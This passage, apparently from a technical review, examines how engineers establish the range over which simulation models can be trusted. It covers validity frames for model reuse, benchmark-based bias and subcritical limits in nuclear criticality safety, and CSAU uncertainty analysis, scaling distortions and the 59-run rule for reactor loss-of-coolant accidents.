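The search for the boundary along one input starts with two points, one where the decisions agree and one where they differ. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Eight such steps reduce a 200-metre range to less than a metre. Physical knowledge can further reduce the number of runs. In Biglari and Denil's example, a 15,220-kilogram machine cannot brake safely on a 19-degree slope. An engineer can conclude without more runs that braking would also fail with a heavier machine or on a steeper slope.

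Biglari and Denil's example is a three-lane highway with six cars around the one under control. For each surrounding car, the search finds the positions at which both simulations lead to the same decision. It then looks for a speed limit at each of those positions and an acceleration limit at each combination of position and speed. With 50 positions, 50 speeds and eight steps per search, finding the acceleration limits alone takes 20,000 comparisons per car. They recognize that the method scales poorly and that problems with many inputs need better algorithms.

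The search also depends on Biglari and Denil's assumption that, for a car ahead, the simpler model is valid at all distances beyond a certain point. This assumption can easily fail when the models' output is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the detailed simulation recommends changing lanes when the car ahead is within 65 metres, and the simpler model does so when it is within 55. Their decisions then differ only between 55 and 65 metres. A search from 30 to 200 metres first tests 115, 72.5 and 51.25 metres. The decisions agree at all three distances, so the search continues towards 30 metres and marks the whole range as valid.

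Even a correctly located boundary applies only to one decision rule. If engineers change the rule for when the car changes lanes, they have to run the search again, because differences between the models that did not matter before may now change the decision. Biglari and Denil also treat the detailed simulation as the truth, and they acknowledge that one case study cannot support general conclusions.

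### Formats, industrial use and cost

Most of the evidence for validity frames comes from small demonstrations, many of them by overlapping groups at the University of Antwerp and the research centre Flanders Make. The resistor and the filter are the strongest cases because they include measurements of real components, while the suspension and highway examples compare only simulations.

Industry has made more progress on describing models than on establishing their limits. A group of French and German automotive companies developed the Model Identity Card, a table of a simulation model's essential properties. According to *Provision of Simulation Models*, a template from the industrial digital twin association IDTA, the card covers ports, parameters, verification and validation. Renault built its own version, but Hallak and colleagues report that managing the company's models remains difficult.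 Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin object in *A Framework for Managing Conceptual Traceability in Simulation Experiments* that the card's entries are plain text without formal meaning and have no links to the experiments behind them. Readers may therefore be unable to check where a range on the card came from.

The closest thing to a common format is MIC Core, a set of basic fields that different model descriptions can share. IRT SystemX's *MIC Core* (2025) lists avoiding inappropriate use of models among its benefits. SystemX and prostep ivip, which started MIC Core, describe it as a cooperation between organizations and are open to handing it to an official standards body later. Japanese automotive organizations have also joined. Shared fields would help software find a model's declared range of validity, but someone would still have to test whether that range is right.

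Barbedienne, Silande and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Renault and Stellantis, tried a related framework on the industrial problem of fitting a fuel-cell model into a thermal model of an electric vehicle. They used the framework to specify the model and assess its credibility. They left the credibility of simulations built from several models to future work, although automatic model combination most needs support there.

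Researchers have also not settled on a formal definition of a validity frame, and in 2023 Mittal and colleagues found no precise, general one in the literature. They began building an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can search, to link each model to its tests, error measure and tolerance. Software could then find models that passed under particular conditions, or reuse old tests when the tolerance changes. The group described the ontology as work in progress. Their later framework covers experiments more generally, and its proof of concept records a simulation of one electronic filter.

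Little is known about how much work validity frames add or save. Van Acker and colleagues claim that frames drastically reduce testing effort, but they do not measure the reduction. They also note that frames require more work during design, so the net saving depends on how often engineers reuse the components.

Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues (2025), in *Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, study a related problem, the reuse of earlier simulation results. In an industrial case, they searched 490,000 possible battery configurations for large earth-moving machines. The search needed only 24 simulations on average when they reused results from roughly similar configurations, but 1,435 when they defined similarity much more strictly. The 24-simulation search was less precise. It allowed differences of up to 5 volts in a range only 10 volts wide, and it left about 62,000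 configurations in the final selection, compared with about 3,600 under the strict definition.

These figures do not include the work of finding the models' limits, because Cederbladh and colleagues assume that engineers have already validated the models. The savings also depend on correct rules for reuse. In their simplified example of a braking train, the formula for acceleration omits the division by mass, so it predicts that a heavier train stops sooner. With a fixed braking force, a heavier train actually needs a longer distance to stop, consistent with the rule that a heavier machine is harder to stop on a slope. Software that used the train formula to decide when to reuse results could approve an overloaded train because a lighter one had passed a test.

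## Benchmark experiments in nuclear criticality safety

Reusing an earlier result depends on judging correctly which cases are similar, and nuclear criticality safety has detailed rules for this judgement. Engineers have to show by calculation that uranium or plutonium in a process tank, storage rack or shipping cask cannot sustain a chain reaction. They can't confirm the answer on the real equipment, because starting a chain reaction there would be the accident they want to prevent. Processing plants have had 22 known accidental chain reactions since 1943.

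The quantity of interest is the effective multiplication factor, $k_{\text{eff}}$. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it typically releases two or three neutrons. Some of these escape, some are absorbed without causing fission, and some split other nuclei. $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If $k_{\text{eff}}$ is below 1, the system is subcritical and the chain reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the system is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate. If it is above 1, the reaction grows.

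Most programs estimate $k_{\text{eff}}$ by following many simulated neutrons from collision to collision. At each collision, the program uses tables of nuclear data to look up how likely a neutron of that energy is to scatter, be captured or cause fission. The tables come from measurements and nuclear theory, and in modern programs their errors usually affect the estimate more than the approximations in the simulation do.

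### From benchmarks to a limit

A critical experiment is a controlled laboratory assembly with a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of about 1. Experimenters adjust the water level, the amount of fuel or the gap between two parts until the chain reaction just sustains itself. They then know the true $k_{\text{eff}}$ and can compare it with the value a program calculates. An international handbook describes thousands of configurations in enough detail for others to model them. Evaluators estimate the uncertainty of each configuration and correct for any simplifications, so the expected $k_{\text{eff}}$ may differ slightly from 1.

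Operating power reactors make poor benchmarks, although they are also critical. The temperature, power and water density vary throughout the core, and operators do not measure these variations locally. The correct multiplication factor for a simplified model of the reactor need not be exactly 1 and is hard to establish. The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025), a guide by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that the agency's staff have recommended against using data from operating reactors to validate calculations for spent fuel.

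The guide describes how to derive a limit from benchmarks. The engineer first identifies the materials, shapes and neutron energies in the system to be licensed, under normal and credible abnormal conditions, and selects benchmarks that resemble it. The engineer then calculates $k_{\text{eff}}$ for each benchmark and divides it by the expected value. The bias $\beta$ is the average of these ratios minus 1, so a negative bias means the program underestimates $k_{\text{eff}}$, which is the dangerous kind of error.

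The bias uncertainty $\sigma_\beta$ allows for the scatter of the results, the uncertainty of each experiment and the limited number of benchmarks. Engineers usually make it large enough to give 95% confidence that 95% of similar systems lie above the resulting lower bound. If the results follow a normal distribution, it must be 2.9 standard deviations with 10 benchmarks and 1.9 with 100.

The upper subcritical limit (USL) is the highest calculated $k_{\text{eff}}$ that an engineer may accept as evidence that the real system is subcritical. For a negative bias,

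$$\mathrm{USL}=1+\beta-\sigma_\beta-M_A-M_D$$

$M_A$ is an administrative margin for unanticipated problems, and $M_D$ covers known gaps in the benchmarks. The engineer sets any positive bias to zero, because the NRC has generally not let applicants use one to raise the limit.

The NRC's *Validation of keff Calculations for Extended BWR Burnup Credit* (2018) gives numerical results for a cask of spent fuel from a boiling-water reactor. In one case, it compares fuel near the most reactive point in its life with 103 benchmarks.

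| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Bias | −0.0032 |
| Bias uncertainty | 0.0055 |
| Administrative margin, typical for transport and dry storage | 0.05 |
| Margin for isotopes missing from the benchmarks | 0.0033 |
| Resulting upper subcritical limit | 0.938 |

The engineer adds two standard deviations to the calculated $k_{\text{eff}}$ to allow for statistical noise and checks that the total is below the limit. The administrative margin makes up about four-fifths of the difference between 0.938 and 1, and its size depends on regulatory guidance and on how well engineers know the system.

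Some of the smaller allowances also rest on convention. When the results do not follow a normal distribution, engineers can use the lowest benchmark result as the bound, but they need at least 59 benchmarks to reach the usual confidence. With 30, the confidence is 78.5%, and they subtract an extra 0.02. The NRC guide cites two earlier publications for these penalties but notes that neither documented their basis. It describes the penalties as conservative because they are large compared with typical biases.

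The resulting limit applies only to the computational method that the engineer tested, which includes the program version, the nuclear data and even the computer hardware and operating system. A new program version always requires a new validation, and a patch usually does.

### The traditional area of applicability

In criticality safety, the area of applicability is the range of physical parameters covered by a set of benchmarks. It is the field's version of a validation domain. Engineers check whether a new system falls inside this area before using the bias and bias uncertainty derived from the benchmarks.

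Traditionally, engineers describe a benchmark set's area of applicability by materials, geometry and neutron energy. The materials include the fissile material, neutron absorbers, moderators, which slow neutrons down, and reflectors, which send them back. Chemical form matters too, since hydrogen scatters slow neutrons differently in different compounds. Geometry includes whether the fuel is a uniform solution or separate rods, and where the other materials are. For example, benchmarks with thick steel reflectors may be of little use for validating calculations that involve thin steel panels between fuel assemblies.

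Neutron energy matters because the program uses different parts of the nuclear data at different energies. The handbook classifies a system by the energy range of the neutrons that cause at least half its fissions: thermal below 0.625 electronvolts (eV), fast above 100,000 eV, and intermediate between those values. If no range accounts for at least half the fissions, the system is mixed. Engineers also summarize the spectrum with the EALF, a logarithmic average of the energies of the neutrons that cause fission.

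Existing guidance limits extrapolation to less than 10% beyond the tested range of a parameter and interpolation to gaps of less than 20%. The NRC warns against treating either as a purely mathematical exercise, because the physics can change within those limits. One check is to alter the composition of the modelled system in small steps and confirm that $k_{\text{eff}}$ changes smoothly across the extrapolated range.

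A worked example in the guide shows that the calculated uncertainty may reflect little of the risk of extrapolation. The example fits a straight line to the results of 180 uranium-233 benchmarks as a function of the logarithm of the EALF. The highest EALF among them is 10.1 eV. For a hypothetical system at 50 eV, far beyond the 10% guideline, the line gives a bias of −0.027, compared with −0.008 at 1 eV. The bias uncertainty grows by only about a quarter, from 0.016 to 0.020. The calculation assumes that the same line continues to 50 eV.

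### When the area is too broad

Pooling all the available benchmarks to validate a whole facility at once can mix systems that depend on different nuclear data. Suppose a plant processes highly enriched uranium both as metal and in solution. Fast neutrons cause most fissions in the metal, while water slows the neutrons in the solution. The two systems use almost entirely different parts of the uranium data, so an error that affects one may not affect the other. The NRC guide calculates the bias for each group of benchmarks and for both together.

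| Benchmarks | Bias in $k_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|
| Metal only | +0.00124 |
| Solutions only | −0.00380 |
| Both together | −0.00133 |

An engineer who applied the pooled bias to a solution would correct for only about a third of the program's underestimate. The larger set of benchmarks gives a less safe answer because including the metal experiments makes the pooled bias smaller than the bias for solutions alone.

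Fitting a trend may not solve the problem. The guide also considers a uranium solution in heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. Its EALF is 13.42 eV, between the values for the ordinary solutions and the metals, so predicting its bias from theirs is an interpolation in energy. A line fitted through both groups predicts a bias of −0.00216, but the actual bias is −0.01252. The error is more than 0.01, a fifth of the typical administrative margin for transport casks.

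Neither group tests deuterium, and neither relies on the same part of the uranium data as the heavy-water solution. The graph's axis shows only average energy, so the solution appears to lie inside the tested range. The softball in the falling-ball example had the same problem, because smoothness was not one of the axes used to describe the tests.

### A similarity index based on nuclear data

Over the past 25 years, engineers have developed a way to compare systems by how their $k_{\text{eff}}$ depends on nuclear data. They first calculate each system's sensitivities, meaning the percentage change in $k_{\text{eff}}$ for a 1% change in each item of data. For small errors, the resulting error in $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the sum of the data errors, each multiplied by its sensitivity.

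Nobody knows the actual data errors, but evaluators publish estimates of their variances and of how they vary together, in a covariance matrix $C$. With $S_a$ for the sensitivities of the application (the system to be licensed) and $S_b$ for those of the benchmark, the similarity index is

$$c_k=\frac{S_a^{T}\,C\,S_b}{\sqrt{\left(S_a^{T}\,C\,S_a\right)\left(S_b^{T}\,C\,S_b\right)}}$$

This is the correlation between the two systems' errors in $k_{\text{eff}}$ caused by shared nuclear data. A value of 1 means the two errors rise and fall in exact proportion. A value of 0 means they are uncorrelated, so the benchmark gives no information about the application's bias from nuclear data.

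Oak Ridge has traditionally treated benchmarks with a $c_k$ above 0.9 as similar and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginally similar. Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues add in *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety* that experts discourage using benchmarks below 0.8. Many studies use 0.8 as the cutoff.

The index depends on the estimated uncertainties as well as on the two systems. Suppose the nuclear data consist of only two independent numbers, one for plutonium and one for uranium. The application is spent fuel that is equally sensitive to both, so $S_a=(1,1)$. The benchmark is sensitive only to plutonium, so $S_b=(1,0)$.

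| Variance of plutonium data | Variance of uranium data | Calculation | $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $4/\sqrt{5\times4}$ | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4 | $1/\sqrt{5\times1}$ | 0.45 |

In the first row, plutonium is the main source of uncertainty, and the benchmark tests it. In the second, uranium is the main source, and the benchmark provides no information about it. The benchmark therefore goes from almost "similar" to unusable, although the fuel and the experiment are the same in both rows.

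### How new uncertainty data changed the verdict

*Development and Testing of Neutron Cross-Section Covariance Data for SCALE 6.2*, by Marshall, Williams and colleagues, describes Oak Ridge's update to the uncertainty data in its SCALE software. For slow neutrons, the uncertainty in the average number of neutrons released per fission of uranium-235 rose from about 0.31% to 0.39%, while the corresponding uncertainty for plutonium-239 fell sharply.

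With the older nuclear data, a few conventional mixed-oxide benchmarks, whose fuel contains both uranium and plutonium, reached the 0.8 threshold when compared with spent fuel from a pressurized-water reactor. According to the NRC guide, the only mixed-oxide benchmarks to reach it with the new data were the French HTC experiments, which used rods made to imitate the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel. A later release of nuclear data brought some of the conventional benchmarks back above the threshold.

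The same update had the opposite effect on the boiling-water reactor cask, whose fuel contained less plutonium. The number of benchmarks above 0.8 rose from 67 to 111, and the number above 0.9 rose from none to 42. After removing a few benchmarks with technical problems, the NRC study compared the new set of 103 with the old set of 62. The bias and its uncertainty totaled about 0.0087 with the new set and 0.0088 with the old one, so in this case a large change in which benchmarks counted as similar hardly affected the limit.

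The uncertainty data are hard to test. Marshall and colleagues compared calculated and measured values for 401 benchmarks. If the uncertainties were realistic, about 68% of the differences should have been within one standard deviation, but about 92% were, so the stated uncertainties are probably too large on average. A uniform overestimate would not affect $c_k$, because multiplying every variance by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. But the overestimate may not be uniform, because all 123 benchmarks with low-enriched uranium rods were within one standard deviation, compared with 65% of those with mixed-oxide rods. The mixed-oxide result is uncertain, because every outlier came from a single series that may have been poorly described.

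Two systems can have a high $c_k$ but different biases. Seo and colleagues point out that the formula cancels out the size of the sensitivities. For example, a benchmark with sensitivities of (1,1) and an application with (2,2) have a $c_k$ of exactly 1, but the same data errors cause twice the bias in the application. Averaging the biases of such benchmarks would therefore give half the right correction.

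The index can also give little weight to a material that is essential for safety. A panel with a lot of boron absorbs nearly every slow neutron that reaches it, so a small change in the boron data barely affects $k_{\text{eff}}$, even though removing the panel might make the system critical. Engineers may therefore have to include benchmarks for such panels even if $c_k$ does not indicate that they are needed.

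### Filling a gap in the benchmarks

The application often contains a material that is missing from every similar benchmark. For example, the 103 benchmarks for the boiling-water reactor cask contain no plutonium and none of the fission products that build up in used fuel. Adding a few experiments with the missing material does not help much. If the material causes a bias of −0.01 and three benchmarks out of 100 contain it, the average bias changes by only 0.0003. A separate series of experiments, some with the material and some without, can be more informative because the engineer can see whether adding the material changes the bias. This can be true even if the series does not otherwise resemble the application.

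If the missing material absorbs neutrons, the engineer may be able to leave it out of the model. The calculated $k_{\text{eff}}$ then rises, and if it is still below the limit, the absorber does not need to be validated. This approach is simple, but the operator may have to store less material or space it further apart.

Otherwise, the engineer can calculate a margin from the uncertainty data. Multiplying the sensitivity to each isotope by the uncertainty of its data gives the likely error in $k_{\text{eff}}$. For the cask, two standard deviations come to 0.00175 for plutonium and americium, 0.0009 for gadolinium-155, and 0.0006 for the remaining fission products and minor actinides. These add up to the 0.0033 used in the limit calculated earlier. With the older uncertainty data, the sum would have been about 0.0041. The NRC study notes that keeping the higher allowance for plutonium would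 be conservative, in case later releases revise the uncertainty again.

A cruder calculation can be easier to defend. For a panel heavily loaded with boron-10, the NRC guide suggests changing the boron content by 10% and using the effect on $k_{\text{eff}}$ as the margin. The uncertainty in the boron data is at most 2%, so this change exaggerates it by a factor of five, which the guide describes as arbitrary.

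New critical experiments would provide direct evidence, but they cost $425,000 to $2.1 million and take 24 to 54 months, according to notes published by the NRC. Few laboratories still perform experiments that simulate a particular plant's operations, so engineers mostly rely on benchmarks built for other purposes.

### Cylinders of higher-enriched uranium

The NRC has noted that fewer benchmarks exist for uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. In *Applicability of ORCEF UF4/CF2 Experiments to Validation of 30-Inch UF6 Cylinders*, Marshall and Greene studied the steel cylinders that carry uranium hexafluoride before it becomes fuel. US rules exempt engineers from considering water leaking into these cylinders, so the models contain little to slow the neutrons, which cause fission mainly at intermediate energies.

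Oak Ridge had run 52 experiments in the 1940s and 1950s with blocks of uranium tetrafluoride and Teflon, chosen to imitate uranium hexafluoride. Marshall and Greene expected many of these experiments to be similar to the cylinders, but few were.

| Enrichment | Transport conditions | Benchmarks reaching 0.8 | Highest $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Normal | 0 | 0.796 |
| 7% | Accident | 1 | 0.846 |
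| 10% | Normal | 5 | 0.870 |
| 10% | Accident | 6 | 0.894 |

The experiments used more highly enriched uranium than the cylinders, and the closest matches contained no steel. The traditional parameters also did not reliably indicate similarity. Two of the experiments had EALF values of 8.05 and 7.16 eV but $c_k$ values of 0.49 and 0.37. Among other differences, the second had a sheet of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, between the core and the reflector. An average energy does not show how such a sheet changes the distribution of energies around it.

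The comparison also suggests how to design better experiments. Adding steel would make some benchmarks more similar to the cylinders, provided it did not change the neutron energies too much. The chemical form of the uranium may matter less than engineers once assumed. Marshall and Greene compared 70 experiments on uranium dioxide in wax with two of the fluoride experiments and found $c_k$ values from 0.82 to 0.92. If the cylinders show similar values, laboratories could imitate them without handling uranium hexafluoride. But the two fluoride experiments had much lower neutron energies than the cylinders, so the idea still needs testing at the higher energies.

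### Benchmarks that share the same errors

Laboratories usually run critical experiments in series, changing the spacing or the water level while reusing the same fuel. This saves money, but an error in measuring the fuel's composition affects every experiment in the series. The consensus standard therefore recommends drawing benchmarks from several independent series.

Selecting by similarity can work against this. The 42 benchmarks with a $c_k$ above 0.9 for the boiling-water reactor cask come from three series in the handbook. All three took place at the same Babcock and Wilcox laboratory, with the same fuel rods at the same spacing. If each pair of experiments has a correlation $\rho$ between its errors, the average of $n$ experiments is only as precise as the average of

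$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n=42$ and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlations are unknown, and analysts working from the same description of an experiment can calculate very different values.

None of the NRC guide's methods for calculating the bias uncertainty from a set of benchmarks accounts for these correlations. Ignoring them tends to make the uncertainty too small and the limit too high. In 2015, Sobes, Rearden and colleagues proposed a way to include the correlations, but regulators and engineers still have no standard method for estimating them.

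### The debate over the thresholds

In the cylinder results for 7% enrichment under normal conditions, the best benchmark falls 0.004 short of the 0.8 cutoff, so a strict reading leaves the engineer with no benchmarks. A higher cutoff gives a closer match but fewer experiments, often from fewer laboratories. A lower one adds data but may dilute the bias, as the metal experiments did for the uranium solutions.

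The boiling-water reactor study provides some evidence of dilution. The average bias of the 103 benchmarks, weighted toward the more precise experiments, is −0.0032. But the less similar benchmarks tend to have higher calculated values, and a line fitted against $c_k$ gives a bias of −0.0059 when extended to a perfect match of 1. The same procedure gives −0.0036 for the older set of 62. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the extrapolated bias more than the average.

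Researchers at Oak Ridge have begun to study this trade-off systematically. Reed, Karriem and Marshall (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sensitivity/Uncertainty-Based Selection Criteria on Computational Bias Prediction*, set out to measure how the predicted bias changes with the minimum $c_k$. Fassino and Marshall (2024) continued the work in *Assessing the Impact of Sensitivity/Uncertainty Selection Criteria on Computational Bias Prediction*. Karriem, Greene and Bowen (2025), in *Reassessing the Origins and Contemporary Relevance of ck Acceptability Parameters*, revisited the original reasoning behind the criteria and said that their effectiveness in practice may not be fully understood.

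An alternative to a fixed cutoff is to weight the benchmarks by similarity. Whisper, a method from Los Alamos National Laboratory, does this and usually requires more benchmarks when the best match is poor. By default, it requires a total weight of 25 if the best benchmark has a $c_k$ of 1, and 30 if the best has 0.95. It also adds a margin of 0.005 for undetected errors in the program. When the guide was published, the NRC had not thoroughly reviewed Whisper for general use at the facilities it licenses.

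Another approach adjusts the nuclear data until the calculations fit many benchmarks at once, then applies the corrections to the new system. This can account for differences in the size of the sensitivities, which simple averaging ignores. However, it relies even more heavily on the uncertainty data and on knowing the correlations between experiments. The NRC guide rules it out for now as the primary way to determine the bias. The guide keeps $c_k$ for selecting benchmarks, but advises engineers to judge what value is high enough for each application.

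## Scaled tests and expert ranking in reactor accident analysis

Engineers who study large loss-of-coolant accidents rely on smaller rigs, tests of single components and expert judgement about which physical processes matter most. Nobody can break a main coolant pipe in a full-size nuclear plant to test a computer program, so these engineers have no benchmark like the critical experiment, which measures the same quantity that a criticality engineer has to predict.

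In a pressurized water reactor, the accident has three phases. During blowdown, the hot water boils and rushes out of the broken pipe. During refill, emergency systems pump cold water into the bottom of the reactor vessel. During reflood, the water rises through the core and cools the fuel, which is still producing heat from radioactive decay. Analysts focus mainly on the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel reach. US rules limit it to 2,200°F.

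### The 1988 rule change

From 1974, US plant owners had to calculate this temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as decay heat 20% above the standard value. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early study that removed five of these assumptions one after another. Together, the five had raised the calculated peak during reflood by about 700°F.

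The NRC concluded that such large margins restricted some plants unnecessarily and did not show what would happen in an accident. Its final rule (Federal Register, 1988) lets owners keep the old method or calculate realistically. Those who calculate realistically must estimate the uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

The rule does not prescribe how to calculate that probability. In an internal NRC memo about the draft, a branch chief had called this "a fatal flaw", because staff would have to decide case by case how much caution to require. The commission responded only in part, stating that it considered the 95th percentile high enough and acknowledging that the calculations were too complex for a fully rigorous probability.

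The rule also deals with errors that cancel. Owners must report within 30 days if the absolute shifts in peak temperature from corrections and changes to a model add up to more than 50°F. The commission still let owners keep the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation in approved models, even though research had shown that it overestimates cooling under some conditions, because pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the models outweighed this error. Owners would lose this permission if their changes lowered the calculated peak by 50°F or more, so the correlation was acceptable only as part of a particular model.

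### The fourteen steps of CSAU

The NRC assembled a group from its own staff, national laboratories and universities to show that the uncertainty could be quantified. According to a presentation at the RELAP5/3D Users Seminar (2003), nobody in the group came from industry. The group developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty method (CSAU), which also gave the NRC a tool for auditing owners' submissions. The NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (1989) gives the full account.

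The method has three elements. Steps 1 to 6 compare what simulating the accident requires with what the code can do, steps 7 to 10 measure the code's accuracy, and steps 11 to 14 calculate the uncertainty for the plant.

| Step | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Specify the accident scenario |
| 2 | Select the plant |
| 3 | Identify the physical processes and rank them by importance |
| 4 | Choose a "frozen" version of the code, which nobody may change during the analysis |
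| 5 | Assemble the code's documentation, including the source, data and accuracy of each correlation |
| 6 | Decide whether the code can handle the scenario |
| 7 | Choose a matrix of tests that cover the important processes and any weaknesses from step 6 |
| 8 | Divide the plant into computational cells, and use the same division when simulating the tests |
| 9 | Compare the code with the tests to find its bias and scatter |
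| 10 | Compare results at different scales to find any effect of size |
| 11 | Estimate the uncertainty in the reactor's condition when the accident starts |
| 12 | Run the plant model to see how each uncertainty affects the peak temperature |
| 13 | Combine the biases and uncertainties |
| 14 | State the total uncertainty |

Step 3 produces a phenomena identification and ranking table, usually called a PIRT. Analysts list the processes that occur in each component and judge how strongly each affects the quantity of interest. They rank the processes because nobody has the resources to quantify the uncertainty of every one. They use the table to decide which correlations to check in step 6 and which tests to choose in step 7. If the experts rank an important process too low, the later steps may never examine it.

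A CSAU result applies to one scenario, one plant design and one code version. In this respect CSAU produces a domain-of-validity statement, although the statement covers only a single type of accident.

### The original demonstration

The group applied the method to a large break in the cold leg, a pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor vessel, in a four-loop Westinghouse plant. It used version 14.3 of the code TRAC-PF1/MOD1. The experts ranked six phenomena highly:

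- flow through the break
- heat stored in the fuel and the fuel's response
- the behavior of pumps carrying a mixture of steam and water
- steam binding, in which steam in the loops slows the reflooding of the core
- bypass, in which emergency water escapes through the break before reaching the core
- gases that do not condense

The comparison in step 6 showed that TRAC could simulate most of this but had no model for gas dissolved in the water.

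The group varied seven parameters for the blowdown peak. Four concerned the fuel: the power of the hottest rod, the conductivity of the fuel, the conductance of the gap between fuel and cladding, and the heat transfer from rod to coolant. The other three were the break flow, the pump performance and a temperature threshold in the boiling model. The group had no evidence for any particular distribution, so it treated all values within each parameter's range as equally likely.

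Boyack and colleagues used 184 calculated temperatures to fit response surfaces, simple formulas that approximate the code's results. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the parameters and used the formulas to estimate the peak temperature for each. Finally, they added separate corrections for effects that the sampling had not covered. Values below are in °F.

| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
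|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Correction for the hottest channel | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | Not applicable | +18 | +18 |
| Faulty implementation of a heat-transfer correlation | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding | Not applicable | −9 | +106 |
| Bypass of emergency water | Not applicable | −34 | −34 |
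| 95th percentile with corrections | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The final value of 1,572°F is 628°F below the limit. The second reflood peak was the lowest of the three in the sampling results, but corrections totalling 236°F made it the highest. The two largest corrections came from defects in the code, which developers could fix. The result that mattered for safety therefore depended heavily on engineers finding those defects and bounding their effects one at a time.

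When the commission published the rule in September 1988, two groups of reviewers had made generally favorable comments on the method, but some reviewers doubted that anyone could complete the demonstration for reflood and for small breaks. Boyack and colleagues presented the reflood results a month later, but their demonstration did not include a small break.

### Why a small rig distorts the accident

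A small rig would reproduce the plant's behavior if every relevant dimensionless group had the same value in both, but this is generally impossible. For water flowing at speed $u$ through a horizontal pipe of diameter $D$, two groups that matter are the Reynolds number, which is proportional to $uD$ in a given fluid, and the Froude number,

$$\mathrm{Fr}=\frac{u}{\sqrt{gD}}$$

The Froude number affects whether steam and water separate into layers. If a test rig uses water at the plant's temperature and pressure in a pipe half as wide, the water must flow twice as fast to keep the Reynolds number the same but about 30% slower to keep the Froude number the same, so no single speed preserves both.

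The *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023) defines a scaling distortion as any difference between a quantity's value in the plant and its value in an experiment or calculation. Designers of test rigs usually match the most important processes and accept distortion in the rest. But different processes matter most at different stages of an accident, so a rig that represents blowdown well may represent reflood badly.

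Most rigs that simulate a whole reactor system use power-to-volume scaling. Designers reduce the power and the volume by the same factor, and often keep the plant's full height. Events then take about as long as in the plant, and gravity drives the water through the loops about as strongly. But the rig is tall and thin. At full height and 1/48 of the volume, a vessel has about one-seventh of the plant's diameter and seven times as much wall area per litre of water. At 1/712 of the volume, it has 27 times as much. The walls therefore store and lose too much heat, and the narrow vessel suppresses sideways flow.

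Experimenters look for such effects with counterpart tests, which repeat one scenario in several rigs under matching conditions. Five full-height rigs, with volumes from 1/712 to 1/48 of a plant's, gave similar overall results for a small break. The largest rig's equivalent diameter is about four times the smallest's, but the plant's is seven times the largest rig's. Mascari and colleagues warn that agreement between rigs does not guarantee that the results extrapolate beyond the largest one.

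Tests of single components can be much larger, and they showed how size affects bypass. During refill, emergency water has to flow down a ring-shaped gap inside the reactor vessel while steam flows up, and the steam can sweep the water out of the break. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared TRAC with tests at 1/15, 2/15, 1/5 and full scale. TRAC predicted that too much water would reach the bottom of the vessel at the small scales, which is the dangerous kind of error, but too little at full scale. The bypass correction in the demonstration is therefore negative, and an analyst with only the small-scale tests would have corrected in the wrong direction.

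A member of the public had objected to the 1988 rule because full-scale bypass data were not yet available. The commission replied that it needed full-scale tests only to confirm the small-scale results and quantify the uncertainty due to size, and that the first such test had shown more margin than expected. The commission was right that the small-scale results were pessimistic about the plant, but the full-scale tests also reversed the sign of the code's error. Mascari and colleagues conclude that flow patterns can change with size in ways that scaling cannot predict.

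Because of such distortions, engineers can seldom apply measurements of steam-water flow from a rig directly to a plant. Instead, they use the code to extrapolate from the rig to the plant, after checking that it predicts tests at several scales with the same equations and similar computational cells. However, many of the code's correlations come from small rigs and steady flows, while the accident involves a large plant and rapid changes. Reactor accident analysts still have no generally accepted criterion for how much distortion is too much, whereas criticality engineers can at least calculate the similarity index $c_k$ and debate the cutoff.

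### The 59-run rule

Many later analyses replace the response surface with a simpler statistical method, which the German safety organization GRS developed from a formula published by S. S. Wilks in 1942. Analysts assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, draw random values for all the inputs at once, run the code, and repeat. They can then use the largest result as an upper bound.

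Each run has a 95% chance of landing in the lower 95% of the possible outcomes. The largest of $n$ results fails as a bound on that 95% only if all $n$ runs land there, which has probability $0.95^n$. The confidence in the bound is therefore

$$1-0.95^{n},\qquad 1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.95$$

With 58 runs the confidence is just under 95%, so 59 is the minimum. The same arithmetic gives the minimum of 59 criticality benchmarks when results are not normally distributed. The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, whereas a response surface usually needs more runs for each added parameter.

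The largest of only 59 results varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. It has about a 45% chance of exceeding even the 99th percentile, which would make the plant look worse than necessary. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) recommends considering 150 to 200 runs, especially when the bound is near the legal limit. With 181 runs, for example, analysts can use the fifth-largest result with the same 95% confidence, and the chance of exceeding the 99th percentile drops to about 4%.

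The draws must be independent, so schemes that spread the samples evenly may invalidate the formula. Crashed runs also matter because they may have had the highest temperatures. With 93 runs, the second-largest result is a valid bound, so if one run crashes, analysts can assume that it would have been the largest and use the highest remaining result.

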